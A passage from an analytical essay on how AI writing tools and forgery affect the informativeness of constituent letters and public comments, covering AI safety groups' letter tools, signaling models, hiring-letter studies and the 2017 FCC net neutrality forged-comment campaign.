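PauseAI organises protests and local groups as well as letter-writing to show that voters care. Its argument for letters depends on the effort they take. Da Rui and Fournes write that representatives judge mass mail less by its prose than by its volume and the engagement behind it, since each sender has taken the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. In the same passage, they recommend tools that let supporters register their concern in a minute without composing anything. Such tools can increase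 the volume of mail, but they also remove much of the effort that was supposed to impress representatives.

### Estimating the cost of a vote in Congress

*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost of changing the outcome of a vote with letters. Its four-step calculation starts from Bergan's two experiments in state legislatures but assumes smaller effects than he found.

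1. Estimate how much one message raises a legislator's support for a bill.
2. Convert this into a change in the whole legislature's vote. One message reaches one legislator, so its effect on the total is smaller in a larger chamber.
3. Use records of past votes in Congress to estimate how often a shift of that size would have changed the result.
4. Scale up from a state to the whole country by population, then double the number of messages because Congress gets more attention.

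To illustrate the first three steps with round numbers, suppose 22 calls raise a legislator's support by 12 percentage points, or about half a point per call. In a chamber of 110 members, each call then moves the overall vote by about 0.005 points. If a shift of one full point would reverse the outcome of 2 per cent of votes, changing one outcome would take about 10,000 calls. Under the post's more cautious assumptions, the median estimates are 17,000 messages for Michigan and 2.2 million for Congress, with a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million.

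The post also says that 19,000 messages would have a 1 per cent chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. This uses its average estimate of 1.9 million messages per outcome, not the median. The median cost of changing an outcome is $58 million, with a range from $4 million to $500 million. Almost all of this is the value of volunteers' time, at about $26 a message, so no campaign would have to raise that much. The author would consider $58 million a fair price for a federal version of California's or New York's AI safety law.

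However, a federal AI bill has to pass both chambers and then get the president's signature or survive a veto, so changing the outcome of one vote doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. Letters might help at each stage, but the $58 million covers only one.

The assumption about close votes is probably also too optimistic. Votes in Congress are often close because the two parties have similar numbers of seats, not because many members are undecided. Applying the effect from Michigan's anti-bullying bill to a party-line vote assumes that letters can sway members who are under heavy pressure from their own leaders.

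The effect of each message is also very uncertain. The Michigan experiment found no clear difference between 22 calls and 65, so the effect per call could be about 0.55 points or 0.18, depending on the group used. In New Hampshire it was nearly 7 points per email. Adjusting for population narrows this gap but doesn't remove it. The scaling from state to national population also looks odd. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, and multiplying 17,000 messages by twice that ratio gives about 1.2 million. The 2.2 million figure implies a starting state about half Michigan's size.

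Some of the model's errors make it underestimate the effect of letters. It leaves out any effect letters have before a vote, such as persuading a member to sponsor a bill. It also understates what a small campaign can do if the first few messages to each member have most of the effect.

The estimate still helps show how small any one campaign's chance is. Taken literally, it would give ControlAI's roughly 150,000 American messages about an 8 per cent chance of changing one vote in Congress. But those messages mostly expressed concern about superintelligence in general, and the model covers only messages about a bill up for a vote. ControlAI has since supplied a phone script on a specific bill. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* asks callers to urge their representative to cosponsor a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models.

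According to the post, form letters would take about a tenth as long as personal ones, but each would have less influence. With a chatbot, a supporter could produce a personal-looking letter about as quickly as a form letter. In the model, this would cut the cost of a changed vote from $58 million to about $6 million, provided legislators gave these letters as much weight as personal letters written without a chatbot. That assumption is the one most likely to fail once everyone has the same tool.

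### The groups' own letter tools

AI safety groups have made their letters easy to send. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, offered to "draft and send a personalized message" on its page *Reach Your Officials About AI*. Visitors enter an address, choose the issues that matter most to them, and can edit the draft before sending it. The site then suggests a social media post saying that this was "way easier than I expected". CAIS's *Take Action on AI* advertises a similar two-step process.

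ControlAI offers to "generate" a message to an American's senators or a Briton's MP. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* composes a message that the sender can change, and forwards any reply. "Generate" and "compose" could mean that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes the message, or that a program inserts names into a template. ControlAI more likely uses a template, since *Writing Your Representatives* says ControlAI's users choose between a form letter and a message they write themselves, and Witte's volunteer guide, *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, calls ControlAI's message pre-written.

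PauseAI has built two email tools, one that uses templates and one that uses AI. In the *Email Builder*, users choose a concern and a request from menus, and the program inserts the matching text into a standard letter. Users fill in the names themselves. *Write Email Content* is an AI writing assistant that PauseAI made available for testing but did not advertise. It has about thirty fields for details about the recipient and the request. The AI fills in any that the user leaves blank, then drafts the email in several steps. PauseAI warns users to check the result for mistakes. The assistant will draft a letter supporting any position, including one that urges President Trump to speed up AI development.

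| Tool | How it produces the letter | Uses a language model? | Last known to be online |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Drafts a message on topics the user picks | Unclear | November 2025 |
| ControlAI | Generates a message for the user's legislators | Probably not | August 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Composes a message the user can edit | Unclear | August 2026 |
| PauseAI builder | Fills a template from menus | No | May 2026 |
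| PauseAI assistant | AI writes from details the user enters | Yes | November 2025 |

Only one of these tools clearly uses AI to write letters, and probably few people outside PauseAI knew about it. None of the tools is designed for forgery, but the assistant tends to fill in fields the user leaves blank, which creates a smaller risk. One field covers previous contact with the recipient, so a careless user could send a letter that mentions a conversation that never happened.

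### Why easier letters could hurt every campaign

An individual group has good reason to make letters easier to send, because more supporters will then send them, including some who care about the issue but find writing difficult. PauseAI tells users of its email builder that their email will stand out because few people write to politicians. This claim becomes less true as more groups offer similar tools.

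Suppose ten groups each persuade 1,000 people to write their own letters, and legislators give every letter full weight. An easy-to-use tool would let a group send 3,000 letters instead, but each group that adopts it makes legislators trust all letters less, reducing their weight by 8 percentage points. The first group to switch gains because its 3,000 letters, at 92 per cent of full weight, count as much as 2,760 did before. If all ten switch, the weight drops to 20 per cent, and each group's 3,000 letters count as only 600, fewer than the 1,000 it started with. But no group can gain by going back alone, since its 1,000 self-written letters would then count as only 280.

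The numbers are invented, and the result depends on legislators' offices being unable to tell one group's letters from another's. If they can, a template tool mostly reduces the value of its own users' letters, because congressional staff can discount form letters without doubting the letters constituents wrote themselves. But if a language model words every letter differently, staff may start to doubt the self-written letters too.

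AI safety groups couldn't end the distrust of constituent mail even if they all stopped using AI writing tools. Build American AI, which campaigns against state AI laws, asks its supporters to write to the same offices, and so do groups concerned with health care, guns and immigration. If only the safety groups stopped, they would send fewer letters, and offices would still distrust those letters because of everyone else's.

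## Why effort makes a message informative

When someone spends an evening writing to a legislator, the legislator can infer that the issue matters more to the writer than the evening did. People who care less don't write. The letter therefore signals intensity, or how strongly the writer cares, but only because writing takes effort, since even people who don't care can type "I care deeply about this".

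In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, used the same reasoning. He said that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort", and asked how he can know what really matters to the public if AI reduces the effort to zero.

Interest groups rely on the signal too. For *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers about why groups ask the public to press Congress. He gave more weight to groups' need to show popular support on a particular issue than earlier political scientists had, most of whom thought groups did it for their own purposes, such as recruiting members. Politicians often know roughly which side of an issue is more popular, but they know less about how many people care enough to act. As long as writing takes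 effort, a group will struggle to get its members to write about an issue they find dull, so a large response is hard to fake.

### Who the legislator learns from

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, models when a political leader should pay attention to how many people act. People have private information that bears on a policy decision, and acting takes effort. The leader sees how many people act but not why. Some extremists act regardless of their information, to push the leader their way. Other extremists don't act, hoping that the leader will choose their side in ignorance. Moderates who are nearly indifferent don't act either. The leader learns only from "activist moderates", who care enough to act but do so only if their information supports the cause.

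The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the total number of messages, and changes the policy if the result, the estimated number of activist moderates, is above a threshold. Suppose a House member gets 200 letters against overriding state AI laws and expects about 150 people to write against any such bill. That leaves about 50 letters from people who wrote because of something about this bill. If the member's threshold is 40, the member changes position, although three quarters of the letters were uninformative.

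If letters took less effort to write, some moderates who used to stay silent could pass on what they know. But others who used to write only when they had a good reason might start writing about everything, making it harder for the member to estimate how many letters to subtract.

*A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) extended the argument to people acting both for and against a policy change. Petitions to the Victorian Parliament provide some evidence that legislators respond to such signals. *Constituent-Representative Interaction Outside of Elections* (Goehring and Hanlon, 2025) studied the campaign against the Contagious Diseases Acts, which forced sex workers in some districts to register and undergo medical inspections. MPs whose constituents sent more petitions against the acts were more likely to vote for repeal in 1873, even after the researchers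 accounted for how each MP had voted in 1870. The repeal bill failed, and Parliament did not repeal the acts until 1886.

MPs who received many petitions may have represented places that disliked the acts anyway. To deal with this, Goehring and Hanlon used the timing and location of rallies by the Ladies National Association, which increased petitions from nearby places for several years. The result still suggested that petitions affected votes. A rally could also have influenced an MP directly, for example through the local newspaper, so some of the effect may not be due to the petitions. The rallies made petitioning easier by bringing together supporters who could share the work. So a campaign can reduce the effort of taking part without making the messages worthless, at least if people still have to do something.

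### One letter, with and without effort

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI bill matters greatly to people in the district. Writing a letter takes an evening. If the bill matters greatly, 10 per cent of residents write, and if it doesn't, 2 per cent do. The legislator picks a resident at random and finds that this person has written.

Among 100 districts like this one, the bill would matter greatly in 20, and the chosen resident would write in 10 per cent of those, or 2 districts. The bill wouldn't matter much in the other 80, and the resident would write in 2 per cent of those, or 1.6 districts on average. The bill therefore matters greatly in 2 of the 3.6 districts with a letter, so a letter should raise the legislator's estimate of the chance that the bill matters greatly from 20 per cent to about 56 per cent.

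Now suppose writing takes no effort, so that 60 per cent of residents write if the bill matters greatly and 55 per cent write if it doesn't. The chosen resident writes in 12 of the 20 districts where it matters and 44 of the 80 where it doesn't. The same letter now raises the estimate only to 12 in 56, or about 21 per cent.

When writing a letter takes an evening, a resident is five times as likely to write if the bill matters greatly. When writing takes no effort, they are only 1.09 times as likely. The legislator would then have to pick 18 or 19 residents in a row, and find that all of them had written, to learn as much as from one letter that took an evening, even if the letters were word for word the same.

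### What survives when writing is free

A legislator may still learn a lot by counting letters. Suppose the office knows that its mail comes from 1,000 real residents, each of whom can write once. If writing takes no effort, the office should expect about 600 letters if the bill matters greatly and 550 if it doesn't. Chance would typically move either number by about 16, so the gap of 50 is about three standard deviations. If 600 letters arrive, the legislator's estimate of the probability that the bill matters greatly should rise from 20 per cent to about 98 per cent. If 550 arrive, it should fall below 1 per cent.

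Honest mail that takes little effort to write therefore works like an opinion poll in which people choose whether to take part. But the legislator has to know how many letters to expect. If a dull issue could produce anywhere from 500 to 650 letters, 600 letters are weak evidence that people care. When writing took effort, the office expected about 100 letters on an important issue and 20 on an unimportant one, so a rough idea of the usual number was enough to tell them apart. An office could learn the usual number by comparing issues, but that number will keep changing as more constituents use AI.

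AI-assisted mail mainly makes it harder to tell how strongly residents feel, since each letter still comes from one resident who chose to send it. Forged mail does more damage because it also makes the count unreliable. Suppose the bill doesn't matter much to residents and 550 of them write, but someone sends 50 more letters in the names of residents who didn't. The office counts 600. If it suspects nothing, it becomes 98 per cent confident, wrongly, that the bill matters a lot. If it thinks there is an even chance that someone has added 50 letters, its estimate of that probability stays at about 20 per cent, where it was before the letters arrived.

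If an office knew that exactly 200 of its letters were forged, it could subtract 200 and lose no information. But if it expects about 200 forgeries and is typically wrong by 50 in either direction, the gap in letter counts between an important and an unimportant issue falls from about three standard deviations to less than one.

In *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024) model protests and petitions in which a policymaker sees the total turnout but can't separate informed citizens from activists who turn up regardless. When the uncertainty about activists is large enough, the policymaker learns nothing from turnout. They compare the problem to senators' worries about "bot-calling", or automated calls to their offices.

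The breakdown can also be sudden. Informed citizens take part because they might change the decision. If the policymaker pays less attention to turnout, these citizens have less reason to take part, and turnout then contains even less information. A modest rise in forged mail could in principle make constituent mail less informative in the same way, by discouraging the people whose letters were informative. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, described a similar danger to Planning Magazine. He expects that AI comments will make all comments less credible, and that the safeguards agencies add in response will discourage people from commenting.

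The same model also supports the more hopeful result that honest, low-effort mail can inform a policymaker, but only under certain conditions. When participation requires no effort, either all the citizens' information can reach the policymaker or none can. It gets through if each citizen is well informed and the policymaker wants roughly what citizens want. Requiring effort helps when the policymaker's preferences are further from theirs. On AI bills, a legislator who already leans toward regulation could therefore learn from low-effort letters, while a sceptical one might need to see effort.

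Battaglini (2017) was more pessimistic about petitions and protests, concluding that policymakers can't learn from any number of citizens if each one's information is too imprecise, even when policymakers and citizens want nearly the same thing. The example of 1,000 residents avoids this problem because it assumes that fixed shares of people write, whereas people in these models decide strategically whether to act. The problem is probably more serious for some questions than for others. Most constituents know little about whether independent audits would make AI models safer, but they know whether they are worried about AI.

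### Three costs, and which technology lowered each

To contact a legislator, a constituent has to compose a message, get it to the right office, and show that they are a real person who lives in the district. Email, online forms and AI made different steps easier.

| Technology | Composing | Sending | Proving who you are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Little change | No paper, stamp or trip to the post | No handwriting or postmark, which were weak evidence anyway |
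| Click-to-send form | Almost free, but the letters are alike | The form finds the legislator and delivers the message | Usually just a typed name and address |
| AI | Almost free, and each letter can be different | Little change for one person, but a program can send thousands | No help to an honest sender, but false identities become more convincing |

Of the steps in sending a message, writing it is the one most closely tied to how strongly the sender feels. Proving identity matters more for counting how many constituents wrote, and it is harder for forgers than for residents. A resident has to prove only one identity and already has the documents, while someone sending 50 forged letters would need evidence for 50 people. An office could still keep an accurate count when writing takes no effort, if it asked for proof that residents could easily give. In practice, congressional offices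 ask for little more than an address, and asking for more would put some people off. Kelly Hickler, a planner who works on community engagement, told Planning Magazine that the fear of data leaks can discourage people from commenting.

### Hadn't form letters already done this?

Advocacy groups made it cheap to contact legislators long before chatbots existed. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, pointed out that 10,000 emails cost about as much to produce as 100. In his survey of state legislators, more messages did not change how they responded on prominent issues and made them respond less favourably on obscure ones. He argued that legislators now judge such messages by whether they trust the source, because the number no longer shows how much people care. The Congressional Management Foundation has also complained that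 tools that make it easy to take part produce many emails and calls of little use for making policy.

The finding on obscure issues is unfavorable to AI campaigns, since many provisions of AI bills are obscure. In the experiment on imaginary letters, congressional staff gave more weight to 20 letters than to 2, which seems to conflict with this finding, but they gave no clear extra weight to 200. Both studies therefore suggest that an office soon stops learning from additional messages. Cluverius measured survey responses, not votes, and an office might react differently to messages about a real bill.

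If mail volume had already lost most of its value as a signal, AI could do less damage. But staff could still identify form letters by their duplicate text, and AI removes that duplication. Suppose an office gets 300 form letters and 30 individually written ones. Staff can set the 300 aside and learn from the other 30 that about thirty people cared enough to spend an evening on the subject. If the 300 senders use a chatbot instead, the office gets 330 different letters, only 30 of which took an evening to write. If staff can't tell which ones, they have to either trust all the letters too much or discount all of them, including those 30.

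FiscalNote (2026), which sells a tool for letter campaigns called VoterVoice, reported that sending more messages wasn't getting more attention and named AI as one of the causes. This is weak evidence about legislators because FiscalNote was promoting its own advice on how to regain that attention.

### What happened to job applications

No study seems to have measured how much weight legislators' offices gave to individually written letters before and after chatbots. The best evidence of a written signal losing value comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Employers want to know how good a worker is, which they can't see directly, much as legislators want to know how strongly a constituent cares.

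Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each letter fitted the job, and the website's click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on it. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a given worker wrote better-tailored letters when they spent longer on them. At that time, a letter one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15.

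Employers had good reason to care less about a letter's score, because it had stopped predicting how well the job would go. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose letter scored three points higher on the 18-point scale was about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the difference was about zero, with a margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. Letters written with the website's own AI tool scored more than twice as high on average as letters from before ChatGPT, but the AI-written letters that took longer to write scored lower.

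In 2024, workers who spent longer applying were still more likely to do the job well, but employers could no longer use their letters to identify these conscientious workers. Similarly, some constituents will still care deeply about AI, but legislators may find it harder to tell which ones do.

Before ChatGPT, the average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing an application. If so little effort made an application informative, a legislator could have learned something even from an email that took ten minutes to write. A chatbot can easily imitate that much work.

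In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website after it introduced its AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. The link between a well-tailored letter and a private message from the employer weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, and people who write their own letters to legislators should expect the same harm. The drop was larger among experienced employers. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they began to rely more on workers' records on the website.

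Legislators may do something similar and rely more on organisations they already know, as Cluverius's argument about trust also suggests. This would favour established trade groups over both newer AI safety groups and constituents who have never contacted the office.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carried no information. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or pay after the tool arrived. The two results are compatible, because total hiring fell by only 1.5 per cent in the simulation. An employer who can't identify the best applicant usually still hires someone. Similarly, a legislator who can't tell which constituents care most will still answer mail and vote, so the loss of that information might be hard to see from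 outside.

The comparison between employers and legislators has limits. Employers bear the consequences of bad hires and soon find out whether a worker was any good, so they can learn that applicants' letters have become less reliable. A legislator's aide rarely finds out whether the person behind a letter cared about the issue. Legislators' offices could therefore go on trusting AI-assisted letters for longer than employers did, or distrust all letters because of a few scandals.

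### Whom effort keeps out

Effort screens out people who care but find writing hard, as well as people who don't care. A retired lawyer can write a good letter in twenty minutes, while a care worker on night shifts whose first language isn't English might need three hours and might worry that an official will laugh at her spelling. She could care far more about the issue than the lawyer does and still not write. Graduates already contact Congress more than other people do, and an office that treats silence as indifference will misjudge people who stay silent because writing is hard for them.

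These differences can make letters misleading even when they take effort to write. Suppose a district has 1,000 retired lawyers who are mildly annoyed about one issue and 1,000 care workers who are desperate about another. If 2 per cent of the lawyers and 1 per cent of the care workers write, the office gets 20 letters about the minor issue and 10 about the serious one. If a chatbot makes writing easy for everyone, 25 per cent of the lawyers and 40 per cent of the care workers might write. The office then gets 250 letters about the minor issue and 400 about the serious one, and ranks the two correctly, even though each letter took less effort.

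The job applications provide some support for this. Cui and colleagues found that workers who had written poorly tailored letters before the AI tool arrived improved the most. The tool helped workers one standard deviation above average about half as much as it helped the average worker. But only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and they were already applying for far more jobs than other workers before it arrived. Similarly, AI will help the care worker be heard only if she uses it at least as readily as the lawyer does.

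Earlier changes that made participation easier had similar benefits. Hickler told Planning Magazine that online comments opened public consultations to carers, shift workers, disabled people and people with limited mobility. Anyone who wants to restore the effort of writing would have to justify officials hearing less from these groups.

A letter can also be informative because of what it contains. The care worker may know that her employer's scheduling software keeps assigning one person to lift patients who need two, and an aide can use that fact however little time the letter took to write. Help with English makes the aide more likely to understand it. But a chatbot can also add a convincing incident that never happened, so the aide would have to phone her to check.

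## Forged comments to agencies before generative AI

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on a single proposal, and nearly 18 million of them were forged. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, wanted to repeal the agency's Obama-era net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The repeal went ahead, though the forgeries probably didn't decide it. An industry campaign that forged comments also produced half a million forged letters to Congress. Investigators have documented in unusual detail how the forgers worked.

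### Who forged the comments

Letitia James, New York's attorney general, published the fullest account of the forged comments in May 2021. Her office sorted them into three groups, according to Arbel (2021) in *New York Attorney General*.

| Source | Forged comments | Position | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people who had not agreed |
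| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal | Probably invented |
| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal | Unknown, but many gave addresses outside the US |

The two sides had similar numbers of forgeries, about 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against. James's office counted all but about 4 million of the comments as fake.

The 19-year-old was a college student who used an automated script, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. FCC Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel wrote in a dissenting statement that nearly eight million comments came from email domains associated with FakeMailGenerator.com. That number is close to the student's total, so most of those senders probably never existed.

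Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T, Comcast and major trade groups, spent $4.2 million on its 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. Most of its money came from three of America's largest broadband companies, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. The group engaged in astroturfing, hiding the industry's role by running the campaign through other nonprofits, including the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.

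Internal documents show that the industry organisers hoped the comments would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that they wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position", Law & Crime reported.

### How the contractors faked consent

The industry campaign was supposed to find real supporters through lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. About 80 per cent of the comments were meant to come from "co-registration" and the rest from online adverts. In co-registration, a website offers visitors a reward for their details and shows them other requests alongside it. Here the rewards ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products, and the accompanying request was to join the campaign in opposing net neutrality.

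The contractors mostly copied names and addresses they already had and claimed, without asking, that those people had agreed. Even if they had asked as planned, the comments would have been weak evidence of public opinion, since someone who wants a cheap film may not read the request beside it.

BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one chain of contractors from Broadband for America, through two intermediaries, one a political consultancy, to LCX Digital, a small advertising firm in California. LCX said its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but none of them had agreed to. It took about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database posted online in 2016 and reused roughly 100,000 from an earlier FCC campaign. Another comment supporting repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier.

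Each layer of contractors made it easier for the broadband companies at the top not to know about the fraud. The organisers ignored warning signs, but James's office found no evidence that the companies or their lobbying firm knew about it directly, so it did not find that they had broken New York law.

The penalties fell on the contractors. In 2021 Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000. These three firms had supplied about 5.4 million comments. Three more settled in May 2023 for a total of $615,000 (Khan, 2023, *3 companies to pay $615,000 in NY attorney general investigation*). LCX and its principals owed $500,000 of that, Ifficient $85,000 and Lead ID $30,000. The six firms' payments total about $5 million, slightly more than Broadband for America spent on the comments. The broadband companies paid none of it, so the settlements give a future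 client little reason to check what its contractors are doing. The student was not part of either round of settlements.

### How people noticed

The forgers reused their text. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) analysed the 21.7 million comments filed online between 27 April and 30 August. Only 6 per cent were unique. Seven texts made up 38 per cent of the total, and each appeared more than 500,000 times. Six of the seven opposed net neutrality rules. The paper also found that 57 per cent of comments came with temporary or duplicate email addresses.

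Radio World reported that 475,482 comments arrived on 19 July in the same second, at 2:57:15 p.m. Individuals submitting separately could not have done that, but an organisation might have if it collected comments over several weeks and uploaded them together.

None of these patterns proves forgery. Fight for the Future's *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) objected that Pew's analysis confused legitimate campaigning with fraud. The group had an interest in the argument because its own form letters were among the duplicates, according to MediaPost's *Net Neutrality Commenters Used Fake Names, Temporary Emails, Canned Language*. But its objection was correct. If 94 per cent of the comments were duplicates, there were about 20.4 million duplicates, and James's office counted only about 17.8 million forgeries. At least 2.5 million duplicates were therefore probably ordinary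 form letters that people had chosen to send, and an agency that treated every duplicate as fake would have wrongly rejected them.

Investigators proved the fraud by checking whether people had consented to the comments filed in their names. BuzzFeed News investigated the comments in 2019, and James's office obtained the campaign's internal documents and found where the names came from. Brookings gave the government too much credit when it said the government "foiled" the attempt because the duplicates were so easy to detect. Pew published its analysis about two weeks before the FCC was due to vote, but the vote went ahead, and James's report came more than three years later.

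### Did the forgeries change the rule?

Pai announced his plan to repeal the rules in April 2017, before anyone could comment on it. The FCC then made clear that it would disregard most of the comments because so many were duplicates, according to *The FCC asked for net neutrality opinions, then rejected most of them*, the Benton Institute's summary of a press report. The duplicates are therefore unlikely to have changed the agency's decision. The forgeries on the two sides also roughly cancelled out.

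By contrast, 99.7 per cent of the unique comments favoured keeping the rules, according to a study cited in Free Press' *Study Shows Stunning Neglect of Public Will on Net Neutrality*. Free Press campaigned for the rules, and people who write their own comments aren't typical of the public. Researchers also disagree about the number of unique comments. Pew's figure of 6 per cent works out at 1.3 million, while *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* gives about 800,000, excluding variations on form letters. Even so, the unique comments are hard to read as support for repeal, but the FCC repealed the rules.

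The forgeries may still have helped Pai by making the repeal easier to defend in public. They let both sides claim millions of supporters, and they let anyone dismiss the whole record as unreliable. Without them, most commenters would have seemed to oppose the repeal, though there is no evidence that Pai would have backed down in that case.

Opponents of the repeal sued, and in October 2019 a federal appeals court declined to throw out the whole order but struck down the part that stopped states from making their own net neutrality rules, according to Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). The judges spent 27 of their 146 pages on the FCC's economic analysis, according to Ellig's *Implications of Mozilla for Agency Economic Analysis*. They also sent the order back to the FCC for failing to consider public safety, access to utility poles, and Lifeline, a programme that subsidises phone and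 internet service for poor households, as the Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand* explains. A good comment about emergency services could therefore matter more in court than large numbers of comments that simply opposed repeal.

### What the number of comments counts for in law

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs notice and comment, requires a federal agency to explain the basis for its final rule. Courts expect the agency to respond to any significant issue in the comments, regardless of how many people raise it. The agency may adopt a rule that most commenters dislike if it has the legal authority and good enough reasons.

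The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may post online one example of a million identical comments and treat it as a single piece of information, according to Steven Balla, a political scientist at George Washington University, who was interviewed for *Inside the oil industry’s efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* (Webb, 2025).

An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of the public's views. This argument is most persuasive when a decision depends on values. When the National Park Service proposed opening some of its waters to jet skis, it received thousands of comments against the idea. Choosing between quiet water and jet skiing is a value judgment, so the number of people who care is relevant. According to one legal scholar, the agency never engaged with those comments when it announced its final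 rule. Giving mass comments more weight would also make it more important for agencies to know that they are genuine.

### Do mass comment campaigns change rules?

The most detailed study of this question is *Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues. They examined 22 significant EPA rules from the Obama years, which drew 1,049 mass comment campaigns in total. The median campaign had 285 comments, though a few were enormous. For comparison, they sampled 417 comments from companies and organisations, which tended to contain more legal and technical detail.

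The first measure was how often the EPA mentioned each comment in its official responses. It mentioned about 80 per cent of both the organisations' comments and the mass campaigns at least once, but it mentioned an organisation's comment 14 times on average, compared with 3 for a mass campaign.

The second was whether the final rule moved in the direction the comment requested. Balla and colleagues checked up to five features of each rule, such as how many companies it covered and how soon they had to comply. On average, the final rule matched 42 per cent of what organisations asked for and 26 per cent of what mass campaigns asked for. Bigger campaigns did no better than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.01 between size and success.

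Form letters may explain little of the gap between 42 and 26 per cent. Companies and other regulated interests wrote 81 per cent of the organisations' comments, while environmental groups and their allies ran 68 per cent of the mass campaigns. When the researchers adjusted for who was asking and how long the comment was, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Mass campaigns run by regulated interests got 39 per cent of what they wanted, compared with 16 per cent for those run by environmental groups and their allies. This is surprising because the Obama administration generally agreed with environmental groups. Perhaps the EPA had already given these groups much of what they wanted in its draft, and their supporters then asked for more.

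Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* criticises Balla and colleagues for comparing the success of form letters with that of long comments, as if the two were competing. An environmental group might send the EPA a long comment from its lawyers and 50,000 form letters from its members. Judge-Lord argues that the letters are there to strengthen the lawyers' comment, so researchers should ask whether the group wins more often when it sends the letters too.

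To test this, Judge-Lord grouped organisations into coalitions that wanted the same outcome. The sample had 31 rules with a mass campaign and 45 without, from a wide range of agencies. Coders scored each coalition from -2 (the final rule moved in the opposite direction from its request) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it wanted).

There was little evidence that mass campaigns helped. Business-led and other private interest coalitions scored about 0.4 points higher with a campaign, but that could easily be chance. Public interest coalitions scored about a point lower with a campaign. The letters probably didn't cause the lower scores, because public interest groups often campaign hardest when they expect to lose. The pattern was strongest under President Trump, when many groups were fighting rules they had little hope of stopping. The groups may still have gained members and donors.

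Judge-Lord suspects that campaigns work indirectly, by drawing in members of Congress, but the statistics give this idea little support. In the main model, each additional member of Congress on a coalition's side raised its score by less than 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Both studies compare a draft rule with the final version, so they miss any earlier influence. If officials expect many angry comments and write a more cautious draft, the comments may never come, and neither study would detect the effect. Both are also observational, and Judge-Lord's sample was too small to detect modest effects.

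There are some exceptions. In 2014 the FCC proposed letting broadband companies sell faster access, then reversed its position after receiving many opposing comments, although President Obama had also publicly called for strict rules. For *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Judge-Lord studied 25,000 draft and final policy documents and found that agencies were more likely to address environmental justice concerns when comments raised them. That result fits the legal position fairly well, since those comments gave agencies a specific subject to respond to.

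### Advice to agencies in 2021

A month after James published her report, the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) advised agencies on three kinds of comment. The Conference is a federal body that makes nonbinding recommendations for improving how agencies work. It defined mass comments as those that members of the public submit in large volumes, often with identical text; computer-generated comments as those whose content comes from software; and falsely attributed comments as those that carry the name of someone who didn't submit them.

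For mass comments, the Conference recommended shared software that groups identical texts. Agencies could then display one example online, as long as they counted every copy in the total. It suggested that agencies flag computer-generated comments or store them separately, and use tests such as reCAPTCHA to check that the submitter is human. It also said that people who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous.

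These measures would have had mixed results in 2017. Software that groups identical texts would have made the record far easier to read, but it wouldn't have separated forgeries from form letters that people had agreed to send. A reCAPTCHA might have stopped the student's script but not a contractor who paid people to click, because it checks that a human is submitting the comment, not that the human is the person named on it. Removing forgeries on request depends on victims finding out about them, and few people search government websites for their own names.

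The definition of computer-generated comments also causes a problem that mattered less in 2021. It covers both a forger's output and a comment that a chatbot drafted for the retired nurse in Albany and that she read, corrected and chose to send. An agency following the advice would set her comment apart only because she had help writing it.

The Conference took no position on whether agencies should give any weight to the number of comments on each side. This may have made the recommendations easier to agree on, but how much harm forged comments do depends on the answer. Submitting 8 million forgeries is closer to election fraud if the number matters, and otherwise mainly a nuisance and a wrong to the people whose names were used.

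### Comments as political cover

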